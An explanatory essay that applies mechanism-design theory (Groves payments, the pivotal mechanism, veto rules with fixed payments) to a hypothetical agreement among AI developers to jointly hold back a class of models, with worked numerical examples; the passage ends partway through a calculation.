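# Cost-sharing and veto payments for joint deployment decisions among AI developers

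## What would the developers be deciding, and why would they pay one another?

Groups often have to settle a yes-or-no question whose answer binds every member. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, give the examples of partners who may dissolve their firm and countries that may form a customs union. Usually some members gain from a yes and others lose, and the winners can then pay the losers to agree. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules for what each member states, how the answer is chosen, and who pays whom. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would face such a question if they had to decide together whether to hold back a class of models. Economists wrote most of the theory for public decisions in general, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. The amounts in the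 following example are hypothetical.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, consider a *joint hold*, under which none of them releases models of a stated class until those models pass an agreed safety test. The joint hold is the *proposal*. If they do not adopt it, the *default* applies, and each developer releases its models when it likes. A developer's *valuation*, θ, is the amount of money that adopting the proposal is worth to it compared with the default, and is negative if the developer would lose by it. In millions of dollars, A values the hold at +60, B at +20 and C at −50. Perhaps A sells to hospitals and banks that would cancel their contracts after a public accident, while C has a finished model and would lose months of sales.

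The valuations sum to +30, so the three developers gain as a group. But C loses 50, and if it is free to refuse it will. A and B can change that by paying C:

| Developer | Valuation of the hold | Payment | Result compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +60 | pays 50 | +10 |
| B | +20 | pays 10 | +10 |
| C | −50 | receives 60 | +10 |
| Sum | +30 | 0 | +30 |

The equal split is only one possibility. If A pays 35 and B pays 19, C receives 54 and all three still gain, by 25, 1 and 4. The payments cannot change the total. Each developer's result is its valuation minus its payment, so if the payments sum to zero, the results sum to 30, as the valuations do. Payments that leave everyone ahead therefore exist exactly when the valuations sum to more than zero. If C had stood to lose 85, A and B could have offered at most 80 between them without losing out, and no deal would have been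 possible.

### Restraint in 2026, with and without losers

This question matters now because developers are saying publicly that they may need to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competitive pressure discourages any one company from slowing alone and that the tools for pacing the whole field do not yet exist. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower gains in capability.

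Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, every participant prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so they need assurance that the others will keep the deal rather than compensation for agreeing to it. C, however, prefers the default even if A and B hold back faithfully. Compensation answers C's objection but does not by itself stop A from cheating later.

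It is hard to tell from public statements whether real developers resemble C. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. This is Anthropic's account of itself, and thezvi considers the record mixed. The claim also concerns restraint by one developer, which presumably costs more than restraint that rivals share.

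Neither of the two prominent agreements that developers signed in the autumn of 2026 appears to include payments between developers. Nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the text that Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised, among other things, to disclose the known risks of their models and to build in ways of shutting them down. On money, the Declaration has only a general line that "clear incentives" can encourage safety, and it does not specify who would provide them. It also contains no joint hold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers as internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The signatories set dates for some of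 these steps when they met government officials in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which mentions no payments. Huamani's report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) also mentions no payments, although the plaintiffs allege an actual deal to slow down.

### Why the stated figures are unreliable

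Anyone who knew all three valuations could easily write the table of payments, but each developer knows only its own. C could show the others its accounts, but an audit couldn't verify its loss from a hold, because that loss consists of forgone sales, which can only be forecast.

Suppose the three nevertheless agree to divide the gain equally, based on the valuations they report. They adopt the hold if the reported valuations sum to more than zero, and they set the payments so that each developer's net gain, by its own report, is a third of that sum. If all are honest, each ends up 10 ahead. If C instead reports −74 while A and B remain honest, the reported sum falls to 6. Each developer is then due an apparent gain of 2, so C receives 76. Its true loss is 50, so it ends up 26 ahead.

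A can also gain by understating its benefit. If it reports 36 instead of 60, it pays 34 and also ends up 26 ahead. B can even pretend that it would lose. If it reports −4, it receives 6 for accepting something it wanted anyway.

The incentive has a simple form. A developer that lowers its report by x, while the others are honest, improves its own payment by x and loses a third of x because the reported sum shrinks. Its result is

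x + (30 − x)/3 = 10 + 2x/3, as long as x is below 30.

Each dollar by which a developer shades its report thus earns it about 67 cents, until the hold fails and everyone gets nothing. A developer that guessed its rivals' reports correctly would shade its own by just under 30 and take nearly the whole gain. But all three have the same incentive. If each shades by 12, the reports are 48, 8 and −62, which sum to −6, and the developers reject a hold that was worth 30 to them. They would not know they had made a mistake, because C would have sent the same report if it really stood to lose 62.

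### What a good rule would have to do

The model of Athanasiou and Valletta allows a precise statement of what is missing. It has two alternatives, the status quo and a reform, which correspond to the default and the proposal. A participant's utility, meaning its overall well-being, is

θλ + z,

where λ is 1 if the group adopts the proposal and 0 if it does not, and z is the money that the participant receives (negative if it pays). In words, *utility is valuation plus money*. For C, a hold together with a payment of 60 is worth −50 + 60 = 10, exactly as much as the default together with a gift of 10.

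This assumption allows us to add up the valuations, but it is a strong one. A developer that is short of cash may be unable to pay 50 for a benefit it values at 60. A might also object that C will spend the money on chips for its next model. The formula doesn't account for this effect of C's bank balance on A's well-being.

The default also matters. If a law already prohibited release before the test, the hold would be the default and the proposal would be to lift it. The valuations would change sign, to −60 for A, −20 for B and +50 for C. C would have to pay A and B more than 80 to lift a hold whose removal is worth only 50 to C, so the hold would stay and C would receive nothing.

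The *surplus*, S, is the sum of all valuations when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example S is 30, but it would be zero if C's loss were 85. The *efficient decision* is to adopt the proposal exactly when the valuations sum to more than zero. This definition of efficiency counts only the participants' valuations. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value subscribers get for their money, but the figures for A, B and C do not include such a loss, or any benefit to the public from fewer accidents.

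A rule is *strategy-proof* if reporting its true valuation is best for each developer, whatever that valuation is and whatever the others report, honestly or not. A developer therefore never has to guess what its rivals will report. The equal division of the reported gain fails this test. A simple vote that requires three yeses and moves no money passes, because A has no reason to vote against a hold worth 60 to it, and C has no reason to vote for a loss of 50. However, C votes no, so the hold does not happen.

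A rule is *budget-balanced* if the payments among the participants sum to zero, so no outside money comes in and none is left over. *No deficit* is a weaker requirement: the rule needs no outside money, but some may be left over. If A pays 50 million, B pays 10 million and C receives 60 million, the budget balances. If C receives only 55 million, there is no deficit, but the remaining 5 million must leave the group. If it were refunded instead, a developer that could influence the size of its refund might change its report to do so. If C receives 65 million, the rule runs a deficit of 5 million. Athanasiou and Valletta require only no deficit, which they call feasibility.

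*Voluntary participation* means that no developer ends up worse off than under the default. C must receive at least 50 if the hold goes ahead, and A and B may pay at most 60 and 20. Athanasiou and Valletta impose this condition for every possible set of valuations, so a promise that C will gain on average would not satisfy it. In effect, each developer holds a *veto*, because it can insist on the default whenever the offered terms would make it worse off. Without the veto, A and B might outvote C and pay nothing. The veto also gives C bargaining power, and therefore a reason to exaggerate its loss from the hold.

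### Sharing a cost and compensating a loser

Much of the economic literature deals with a related problem, in which a group shares the cost of something all its members want. Athanasiou and Valletta contrast their work with that of the economist Shinji Ohseto, in whose setting everyone prefers the reform to the status quo and the open question is how to split the cost.

Suppose that the three developers consider building a joint testing laboratory for 45 million. Before paying for it, A values the laboratory at 60, B at 20 and C at 5. Their payments must sum to 45, whereas payments in the joint hold must sum to zero, but one problem can be turned into the other. If each developer starts with an equal bill of 15, the valuations net of that bill are 45, 5 and −10, so C would lose 10 even though it values the laboratory. If A then takes over 5 of B's bill and 13 of C's, these further payments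 sum to zero, as compensation for a hold does. The final contributions are 33, 10 and 2, and all three developers gain.

Everyone can read the builder's invoice, but in the joint hold the corresponding cost is C's loss of 50, which only C can estimate and which C has every reason to inflate. Cost-sharing results that assume a known cost and a project nobody opposes may therefore not carry over to the hold. An actual hold might well involve both sharing a cost and compensating a participant for its loss, since someone would also have to pay for the safety test.

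### Why no outsider pays

No rule can have all of these properties if the developers must fund all the payments themselves. The obvious remedy is outside money. A state or a foundation could promise that, if the hold goes ahead, each developer will receive the sum of what the other two reported, or pay that sum if it is negative. A would pay 30, B would receive 10 and C would receive 80. Each would end up 30 ahead, which is the whole group's surplus, so each would want the efficient decision. No developer could improve its payment by lying, because the payment depends only on the others' reports.

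The funder would spend 60 million to secure a hold that is worth 30 million to the developers. If all three developers secretly agreed to add 10 million to their reports, each would collect another 20 million and the funder's cost would double to 120 million. A public body might still consider this money well spent if the hold protected many other people. But a state that values the hold for its citizens' sake is better understood as a fourth participant, with its own valuation and the same reason as A and B to understate it. Including it only enlarges the group that has to raise the money, so the question here is what developers can achieve when only the participants pay.

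## Why can't the developers fund the efficient decision themselves?

The funder's promise makes it safe for the developers to be honest, but it costs 60 million. The developers could try to keep the promise without the funder by charging themselves fees. Some fees remove the deficit, but none make the payments sum to zero in every case, and fees that cover the whole cost leave some developers worse off than under the default.

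### Payments that make honesty safe

The economist Theodore Groves published the general form of these payments in 1973, and Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, give a modern statement of it. Take one developer and let O be the sum of what the others report. The group adopts the proposal if the developer's own report plus O is more than zero. If the proposal passes, the developer receives O, or pays that amount if O is negative. Whether or not it passes, the developer also receives a further amount, h. This amount may depend on the others' reports but never on its own, and if h is negative it is a fee. The developer's result is therefore

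θ + O + h if the proposal passes, and h if it fails.

The developer cannot change O or h, so its report affects only whether the proposal passes. It wants the proposal to pass exactly when θ + O is positive, and the group adopts the proposal when the developer's *report* plus O is positive. An honest report makes these conditions the same, so no other report can do better.

For A, the others' reports of +20 and −50 make O equal to −30, so A pays 30 if the hold passes. At that price, A wants the hold only if the hold is worth more than 30 to it, and the hold passes only if A reports more than 30. Under the equal division of the reported gain, A earned an extra 16 million by reporting 36 instead of 60. Here the same lie leaves its payment at 30. If A valued the hold at 25 but reported 40, it would pay 30 and lose 5. This is true whether or not B and C are honest, because their reports set A's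 price at 30 either way.

### Two versions of the payments

The funder's promise is the simplest version, with h equal to zero for everyone. Another version, which Edward Clarke had proposed in 1971, is the *pivotal mechanism*. It charges each developer a fee equal to the surplus that the others could have had by deciding without it. That fee is O when O is positive, and zero otherwise. With honest reports, the two versions give these results, in millions of dollars:

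| Developer | Valuation | Others' reports (O) | Funder's promise: payment | Result | Pivotal mechanism: payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +60 | −30 | pays 30 | +30 | pays 30 | +30 |
| B | +20 | +10 | receives 10 | +30 | 0 | +20 |
| C | −50 | +80 | receives 80 | +30 | 0 | −50 |
| Sum | +30 | | 60 from outside | +90 | 30 left over | 0 |

Under the pivotal mechanism, B's fee of 10 cancels the 10 it would have received, and C's fee of 80 cancels its 80. A has no fee, because B and C alone would have rejected the hold, but it still pays 30 million, which equals the combined loss that the hold causes B and C. A is the only *pivotal* developer, meaning the only one whose report changes the decision.

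The mechanism runs no deficit, but C loses 50 and gets no compensation. C would do even worse if its loss from the hold were 85. The valuations would then sum to −5 and the hold would fail, but C would be pivotal and would have to pay 80, the amount A and B would have gained. C would still prefer that to losing 85, so it would have no reason to lie, but it would be paying 80 million to keep a default it already had. The pivotal mechanism therefore fails voluntary participation whether the hold goes ahead or C blocks it.

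The leftover money is also a loss, because A's payment of 30 million equals the whole surplus and the three developers together end up no better off than if they had never considered the hold. They cannot simply divide the 30 million among themselves, because B could then gain by pretending to dislike a hold that it wants. Suppose each developer receives a third of what the mechanism collects. If B reports honestly, its share is 10 million. If B reports −4 instead of +20, the hold still passes because the reports sum to 6, but A now has to pay 54 million and B's share rises to 18 million, a gain of 8 million.

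The money must therefore go to someone whose gain does not matter to the developers. Spending it on the safety test would not solve the problem if the developers would otherwise have paid for the test themselves, because each would then get an indirect refund.

### The size of the outside bill

The cost of the funder's promise follows from a short calculation. Each developer ends up ahead by the whole surplus S, so the n developers together end up with nS. The proposal itself creates only S, so the funder must supply the difference:

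deficit = nS − S = (n − 1)S.

In the example, the funder pays 2 × 30 = 60. If five developers shared the same surplus of 30, the funder would pay 4 × 30 = 120. The funder pays exactly what the decision is worth to the group when there are two developers, and more than that when there are three or more.

The same term appears in Guo and colleagues' formula for the money the pivotal mechanism collects, which is the total of the fees minus (n − 1) times the group's total value from the decision. In the example, the fees of 0, 10 and 80 sum to 90, and subtracting 60 leaves the 30 that A pays.

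Smaller fees would reduce what the funder pays, but even a small fee could leave a developer worse off if its loss could be large enough to defeat the proposal. A developer's result is S + h, and voluntary participation requires this to be at least zero for every valuation the developer might have. When its loss is large enough to defeat the proposal, S is zero, so h cannot be negative. Because h cannot depend on the developer's own report, it cannot be negative in any other case with the same reports from the others. If every developer could have such a loss, none can be charged a fee, and the deficit is at least (n − 1)S.

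The funder's bill would be smaller if everyone were certain that no developer could lose more than 50. Given A's and B's reports, the surplus would then be at least 80 − 50 = 30 whatever C reported, so the rule could charge C a fee of 30. C would receive 50 instead of 80, which would exactly cover its loss, and the bill would fall from 60 to 30. An outsider would still have to provide the remaining 30, and would have to know the limit from a source other than the developers' own claims.

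### Why no other payments balance

A 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, as Guo and colleagues report it, implies that in many settings, including yes-or-no public projects, only Groves payments are both efficient and strategy-proof. This rules out most other payment rules that might have achieved honesty, the efficient decision and a balanced budget at once.

In a yes-or-no decision, if the other developers' reports are held fixed, a developer can face only one payment when the proposal passes. If two were possible, it would choose its report to get the better one. The same is true when the proposal fails. An efficient rule switches from no to yes when the developer's valuation rises above −O. The developer must therefore prefer a yes just above that point and a no just below it, which requires the payment after a yes to exceed the payment after a no by exactly O, as in Groves'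 formula.

It remains to show that Groves payments cannot always balance. Take two developers, D and E, whose valuations may lie anywhere from −1 to 2. Under Groves payments each ends up with S + h. If the budget balances, their results must sum to S, so

2S + h(D) + h(E) = S, which means S = −h(D) − h(E).

D's extra amount depends only on E's report, and E's depends only on D's. The surplus would therefore have to split into one term that depends only on D's valuation and another that depends only on E's. Four cases are enough to show that it does not:

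| | E values the proposal at 2 | E values it at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| D values it at 2 | S = 4 | S = 1 |
| D values it at −1 | S = 1 | S = 0 |

If the surplus split in this way, the two diagonals of the table would have equal sums, because each diagonal contains every term once. The sums are actually 4 + 0 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. No choice of fees or gifts can make them equal, so no rule is efficient, strategy-proof and budget-balanced for D and E. The same check also fails with three developers and eight cases, where 6 would have to equal 9.

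This proof uses only the valuations −1 and 2, but it also requires that values between them be possible. If no others were possible, D and E could adopt the proposal whenever at least one of them reported 2, and make no payments. That rule would be efficient and balanced, and neither developer could gain by lying. It would work because no possible valuation lies close to the switching point, so the payments would not have to match Groves' formula. The value of a delayed release presumably varies without such gaps, but this is an assumption about AI developers that the theory does not prove.

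Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that efficiency, strategy-proofness and budget balance are incompatible in sufficiently general settings. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) cites Green and Laffont's 1977 article for this result. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) credits their 1979 work with the proof for the case where utility is valuation plus money and the valuations are otherwise unrestricted. The impossibility holds even if developers are willing to participate at a loss.

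Nath and Sandholm then showed that the problem remains even when valuations lie in a bounded range. Any strategy-proof and budget-balanced rule that uses no randomness and treats the alternatives alike must still ignore at least one participant's valuation. Their simplest example of such a rule ignores one participant, applies the pivotal mechanism to the rest, and gives the ignored participant the money collected.

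This balances the budget, because the recipient's report cannot affect the amount it receives, but it can lead to a bad decision. If the rule ignored A, then B and C would reject a hold worth 30 to the group. Choosing the ignored developer at random reduces the damage in some cases. In a group of n, the worst-case loss per participant shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but this helps little when only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

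Nath and Sandholm's result applies only to rules that treat the alternatives alike. It doesn't cover the simple vote that requires three yeses, because that vote counts every developer but favours the default. This bias makes the vote miss some good decisions. Veto rules with fixed payments also favour the default, so the result doesn't cover them either.

### Returning part of the money

If perfect balance is impossible, the developers might still recover most of what the pivotal mechanism collects. Martin Bailey in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo in 2006 proposed a way to do this. For each participant, the organisers hold the others' reports fixed and calculate the least the mechanism could collect across all the reports that participant could make. They then refund the participant 1/n of that amount, where n is the number of participants. A participant's own report cannot change its refund,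 so it still has no reason to misreport. None of these minimum amounts can exceed what the mechanism actually collects, so the refunds never create a deficit.

Refunds work very well in some settings. Suppose four airlines bid 10, 9, 8 and 7 for a take-off slot. The pivotal mechanism gives the slot to the highest bidder, which pays the second-highest bid of 9. Each airline then gets a refund equal to a quarter of the second-highest bid among the other three, so the two highest bidders receive 2 each and the two lowest receive 2.25 each. Together the airlines get back 8.5 of the 9, and only 0.5 leaves the group. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer later designed refunds for auctions that return the largest possible share in the worst case, or the largest amount on average.

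In the joint hold, the same method refunds nothing. If A had reported −20, the hold would have failed with nobody pivotal. If B had reported +50, or if C had reported zero, it would have passed with nobody pivotal. For each developer, the smallest amount the mechanism could have collected is therefore zero, and so is the refund.

Better-designed refunds do not remove the difficulty. Apt and colleagues studied a public project whose cost the participants share equally, with each participant's valuation between zero and the full cost. They proved that no deficit-free Groves mechanism can leave the participants better off in total than the pivotal mechanism in some cases without leaving them worse off in others. The proof in the longer paper by Guo and colleagues begins with everyone reporting the highest possible valuation. Nobody is then pivotal, so the pivotal mechanism collects nothing,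 and any refunds added to it cannot sum to more than zero without creating a deficit. They cannot sum to less than zero either, because the participants would then do worse than under the pivotal mechanism. The proof then moves through other cases in which nobody is pivotal, until it has shown that every refund must be zero.

The joint hold has no construction cost to share, so this theorem does not cover it directly. But Guo and colleagues also report an older result of Laffont and Eric Maskin for a choice between two alternatives that cost nothing to carry out. There too, no deficit-free Groves mechanism does at least as well as the pivotal mechanism in every case and better in some. Hervé Moulin extended this result to any finite number of alternatives, and it applies to the developers provided that their possible valuations are not restricted in some special way.

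These theorems compare rules across all possible cases, so they do not prove that the developers must lose the full 30 million in this one. A different Groves mechanism might leave them with more here if it left them with less in some other case. The theorems also depend on the equal shares. Apt and colleagues show that with unequal shares, Bailey and Cavallo's refunds can improve on the pivotal mechanism.

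Something similar could happen with AI developers if outsiders knew enough about them. If everyone knew that A valued the hold at 40 or more, then given B's and C's reports, the mechanism would collect at least 30 whatever A reported. It could safely return 10 of that to A. The other 20 would still leave the group, and C would still lose 50.

All these rules require the efficient decision every time. Apt and colleagues note that giving up some efficiency can sometimes reduce the payments so much that the participants gain overall. In the example, the efficient decision creates 30 million for the developers but the pivotal mechanism takes all of it, so a less efficient rule with smaller payments could leave them better off.

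### When two developers coordinate their reports

A strategy-proof rule prevents a developer from gaining by misreporting alone, but not two developers that agree on what to report. If B raises its report from 20 to 50, the reports of B and C sum to zero and A no longer pays anything. The lie costs B nothing, because the hold would pass without B's support. A saves 30 million and could give B half of it through an unrelated contract.

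Collusion can also produce the wrong decision. Suppose C would lose 85 million from the hold, leaving the group 5 million worse off overall. If A and B each report 100, the reports sum to 115 and the hold passes. Neither A nor B is pivotal, because the other's 100 outweighs C's 85, so neither pays anything. Together they gain 80 while C loses 85. C could stop them only by reporting a loss of at least 200, and it would then have to pay 200.

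A and B would not need an enforceable contract, because neither would gain by breaking the agreement. If B reports 100, A gets the same result whether it reports 100 or its true 60, and the same is true of B. A rule for real developers would therefore need some way to detect coordinated reports, especially if two of the companies already had commercial ties through which one could reward the other.

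### Do people tell the truth under the pivotal mechanism?

Laboratory experiments have given discouraging results even without deliberate collusion. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested a version of the pivotal mechanism and found that misreporting values cost much more than they had expected, for reasons they could not explain. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, by Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), reviews earlier work and reports that the subjects decided in groups of 5 or 10, had the rule explained to them, and made truthful bids less than 10% of the time when each knew only their own value for the project.

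Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, suspected that the subjects could not see why honesty was best. They pointed out that in any particular situation, some lie does just as well as the truth. In the joint hold, for example, A and C's reports sum to +10, so B gets the same result from any report above −10. B could lie many times without getting a worse result, and would learn that honesty was safest only by considering all the reports that A and C might make.

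Kawagoe and Mori therefore varied how much their subjects learned about the payoffs. With no additional information, the outcomes were poor. When subjects experienced a variety of true valuations during the experiment, their reports came closer to the truth. When subjects received detailed payoff tables, significantly more of them reported truthfully. Homma and colleagues report that the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47%, which left more than half untruthful.

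Another possible cause is that the pivotal mechanism has stable outcomes in which people lie, such as the one in which A and B both report 100. Cason and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, note that many strategy-proof mechanisms have this weakness. They compared the pivotal mechanism with a Groves mechanism whose stable outcomes are all ones that honesty would also produce. Subjects chose a best strategy significantly more often under the second mechanism. This suggests that strategy-proofness alone is not enough, and that it also matters how clearly participants can see what they would lose by lying.

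AI companies could hire economists to explain the rule and would have far more money at stake than a laboratory subject, so these rates are a poor forecast of what they would report. But although a company could safely report honestly whatever its rivals did, it would still have to trust that they understood the rule, because the quality of the group's decision depends on everyone's reports.

Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with a much simpler rule, voluntary contributions, in groups of two. Each person offers a contribution, and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise everyone gets their money back. To keep the difficulty equal, they gave subjects only payoff tables for both rules. When each subject knew only their own value, the pivotal mechanism led to the right decision on the project significantly more often. But voluntary contributions left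 significantly fewer people worse off than they would have been without the project, and the total gains subjects took home did not differ significantly between the two rules.

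## What works when every developer has a veto and no outsider pays?

Developers have to give up some good decisions if they want honest reporting to be safe, no outside money, and a veto for each of them. Athanasiou and Valletta showed that only one kind of rule meets these conditions without being needlessly wasteful. Under this rule, the group fixes all payments before anyone states a valuation, and the proposal passes only if every member accepts its own payment. Athanasiou and Valletta call this a reference-consensus mechanism. A plainer name is a *veto rule with fixed payments*.

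### The rule in the joint hold

Let δ be the amount a developer pays if the proposal passes. A negative δ means the developer receives money, and the amounts for all developers sum to zero. If any developer refuses, the default stays in place and no one pays. A developer therefore gets θ − δ if the proposal passes and zero if it fails, so it should accept whenever θ is at least δ.

Suppose A pays 40 million, B pays 15 million and C receives 55 million. If they value the hold at 60, 20 and −50 million, all three accept, gaining 20, 5 and 5 million respectively. They keep the whole surplus of 30 million, whereas the pivotal mechanism would adopt the same hold but take all 30 million from them.

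No developer can improve its payment by lying, because nothing it says affects the payment. It only has to say yes or no to a known price, without stating a value for the hold. This is presumably easier to understand than the pivotal mechanism, which many laboratory subjects misplayed.

But the rule misses some good decisions. If C stood to lose 58 million instead of 50, it would refuse the 55 and the hold would fail, although the group would have gained 22. A and B could afford to offer C more, since the hold is worth 80 to them together. But if C expected a better offer after a refusal, it would also refuse when its loss was only 50. The pivotal mechanism would adopt the hold but do worse here, because it would charge A 38 million and leave the three developers 16 million worse off in total than under the default.

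Fixed payments can block a hold that every developer wants. Suppose the valuations turn out to be 30 for A, 20 for B and 5 for C. All three would vote for a hold without payments, but A will not pay 40 for a hold worth 30 to it.

### Why no other rule is left

The proof starts from a description of all strategy-proof rules, which Athanasiou and Valletta take from the computer scientist Noam Nisan. These rules work like Groves payments, except that the decision need not be efficient. The others' reports set a threshold, p, for each developer. If the developer reports more than p, the proposal passes and the developer pays p. If it reports less, the proposal fails. Either way, the developer also receives an amount g, which, like h in Groves payments, cannot depend on its own report. Under Groves payments the threshold is always −O, but here it can differ. The threshold never rises when the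 others report higher valuations, because extra support for a proposal never makes it fail.

The veto rules out all payments when the default stands. Athanasiou and Valletta put no limit on how much a participant might lose, so voluntary participation requires that each developer be able to block the proposal whatever the others report. If C blocks it, each developer's result is its g. Voluntary participation means that no g can be negative, and no deficit means that they cannot sum to more than zero, so all of them must be zero. C's g does not depend on C's own report, so it is also zero when C does not block. The same reasoning applies to A and B. The group therefore cannot charge C for blocking, as the pivotal mechanism would, or pay anyone for taking part.

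Each developer's payment after a yes is now exactly its threshold, so the thresholds must sum to at least zero whenever the proposal passes, or there would be a deficit. They could still vary with the reports. As all three developers report higher and higher valuations, each threshold falls or stays the same, but the sum can't drop below zero. Each threshold therefore approaches a lowest level, and these lowest levels also sum to at least zero.

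Suppose that the lowest levels are 45 for A, 18 for B and −55 for C, which sum to 8. The hold can then pass only if A values it at 45 or more, B values it at 18 or more, and C loses no more than 55. In all those cases, the three would also accept fixed payments in which A pays 40, B pays 15 and C receives the total of 55. Fixed payments that sum to zero and that all three would accept in such cases can be found for any lowest levels. Every rule that meets the three conditions is therefore at least as strict as some veto rule with fixed payments.

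A stricter rule has no advantage. One rule *dominates* another if no participant is worse off under it, whatever the valuations, and some participant is sometimes better off. If the developers replace thresholds of 45, 18 and −55 with payments of 40, 15 and −55, every hold that passed before still passes. A pays at least 5 less and B at least 3 less, while C receives at least as much. Some other holds now pass too, such as one that A values at 42. A plain unanimous vote dominates a rule that never adopts anything, even though that rule is honest, costs nothing and harms nobody.

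Athanasiou and Valletta also prove the converse, that no strategy-proof rule without a deficit dominates a veto rule with fixed payments, including rules that give nobody a formal veto. A dominating rule would have to leave every developer with at least zero, so it could never adopt a proposal whose valuations sum to less than zero. Any developer could then block by reporting a large enough loss, and the earlier argument would again rule out payments under the default. The new rule could not raise anyone's threshold above δ without leaving someone worse off. It could not lower anyone's threshold either, because the thresholds would then sum to less than zero, so it would have to be the same rule.

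This leaves infinitely many rules, one for each set of payments that sums to zero, and none of them dominates another. For example, if A pays C 40 and B pays C 18, C no longer has a reason to veto a hold on which it loses 58. But the same payments would lead B to veto the hold if B valued it at only 17.

### What changes if losses have a known limit

Kuzmics and Steg (2016), in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, studied the same kind of decision but let each participant's valuation lie within known limits. In one of their examples, a castle owner might sell to a group of villagers. The owner would lose the castle, as C loses sales, and all the villagers would enjoy it.

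If the values developers place on a proposal have known limits, other rules become possible once there are more than two participants. Suppose everyone knows that developers D, E and F each value a proposal at between −1 and 3. The group ignores F's report and adopts the proposal if D's and E's reports sum to at least 4. D then pays 4 minus E's report, E pays 4 minus D's report, and F receives both payments. If D and E both report 2, each pays 2 and F receives 4. If they both report 3, each pays 1 and F receives 2. F always receives at least 2 and loses at most 1 from the proposal, so adoption always leaves it better off. D and E cannot change their own payments and never pay more than the proposal is worth to them. This rule, a version of a counterexample by Kuzmics and Steg, is strategy-proof, voluntary and budget-balanced, even though its payments are not fixed.

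This rule works only because F has no say. Kuzmics and Steg prove that under any budget-balanced rule of this kind, whenever the proposal passes, at least one participant could not have stopped it. If every participant could have stopped the proposal in even one case where it passes, the payments must be fixed.

The rule in the counterexample is also wasteful. Suppose instead that D and E each pay 0.5, F receives 1, and all three have a veto. F always accepts, because it cannot lose more than 1. The proposal now passes whenever D and E both value it at 0.5 or more. This covers every case where it passed before and many others, such as when all three value it at 1.5. F may receive less money than before, so the new rule does not dominate the old one, but the group's total gain is higher on average.

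Kuzmics and Steg show that this holds generally. For any beliefs about the likely valuations, some veto rule with fixed payments gives the group an expected total gain at least as high as any other rule that is strategy-proof, is voluntary and runs no deficit. The best payments depend on those beliefs. The result supports fixed payments even if nobody accepts that C's loss could be unlimited.

With two developers, D and E, a balanced budget means that whatever one pays after a yes, the other receives. Neither can change its own payment by changing its report, so neither can change the other's payment either. The amount that passes between them after a yes is therefore fixed.

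### The same result for shared costs

Ohseto (2000), in *Design of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion for a project that everyone wants and whose cost is known. The shares must add up to exactly that cost, and no share can be negative, so nobody can receive compensation. Ohseto proved that any strategy-proof and voluntary rule must fix the shares in advance. Among such rules that sometimes build and sometimes don't, none does better than building exactly when everyone is willing to pay their fixed share.

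This result depends on the veto. In one of Ohseto's examples, a project for three people always goes ahead, and only two of them pay for it. The third person's report determines which of the two pays one third of the cost and which pays two thirds. Nobody can gain by lying, even though the shares vary. But because nobody has a veto, someone who values the project at less than their share has to pay anyway.

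Ohseto's theorem is more general than Athanasiou and Valletta's in one way, because it does not assume that utility is valuation plus money and so also covers participants that are short of cash. The case for fixed payments does not depend on that assumption, at least for the joint testing laboratory.

Ohseto also shows that the group can do better if it can exclude those who don't pay. The laboratory cost 45 million, and A, B and C valued it at 60, 20 and 5. With equal shares of 15 and a veto for each, C refuses and nobody gets a laboratory. If only those who pay may use it, A and B can split the cost at 22.5 each. B refuses because that is more than 20, but A is still willing to pay the full 45. Exclusion does not help with the joint hold, because B cannot be shut out of the benefit when A and C hold back their models, and a hold without C is a different proposal, worth less to A and B.

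Fixed payments also limit what developers can gain by coordinating. Under the pivotal mechanism, A and B could impose the hold on C by each reporting 100, whereas a veto rule lets C refuse. Ohseto notes that Hervé Moulin had already singled out unanimity with equal shares by requiring a veto, equal treatment, and no way for a group to gain by misreporting together.

Secret payments can still do harm here, but less than under the pivotal mechanism. If C stood to lose 58 million, A could privately add 3 million to C's 55 million. The hold would pass, leaving A 17 million ahead, B 5 million ahead, and C no worse off. The deal would not hurt B, because B has accepted its own terms. But if A were known to make such deals, C could claim to need the extra money when it did not.

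### How many good decisions do vetoes cost?

The loss depends on how uncertain the valuations are. Suppose that each developer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, independently of the others, and that the payments are zero. The proposal then passes only if every valuation is positive. For n developers the chance of that is (1/2)ⁿ. When it happens, each valuation averages 1/2, so the group gains n/2 on average. The expected gain is

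(1/2)ⁿ × n/2 = n/2ⁿ⁺¹,

which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.1875 for three.

The yardstick is the average surplus if the group always took the efficient decision, which it could not do on these terms. For two developers the sum of the valuations, s, lies between −2 and 2 and has density (2 − |s|)/4. Only positive sums count, so the average surplus is

∫₀² s(2 − s)/4 ds = 1/3.

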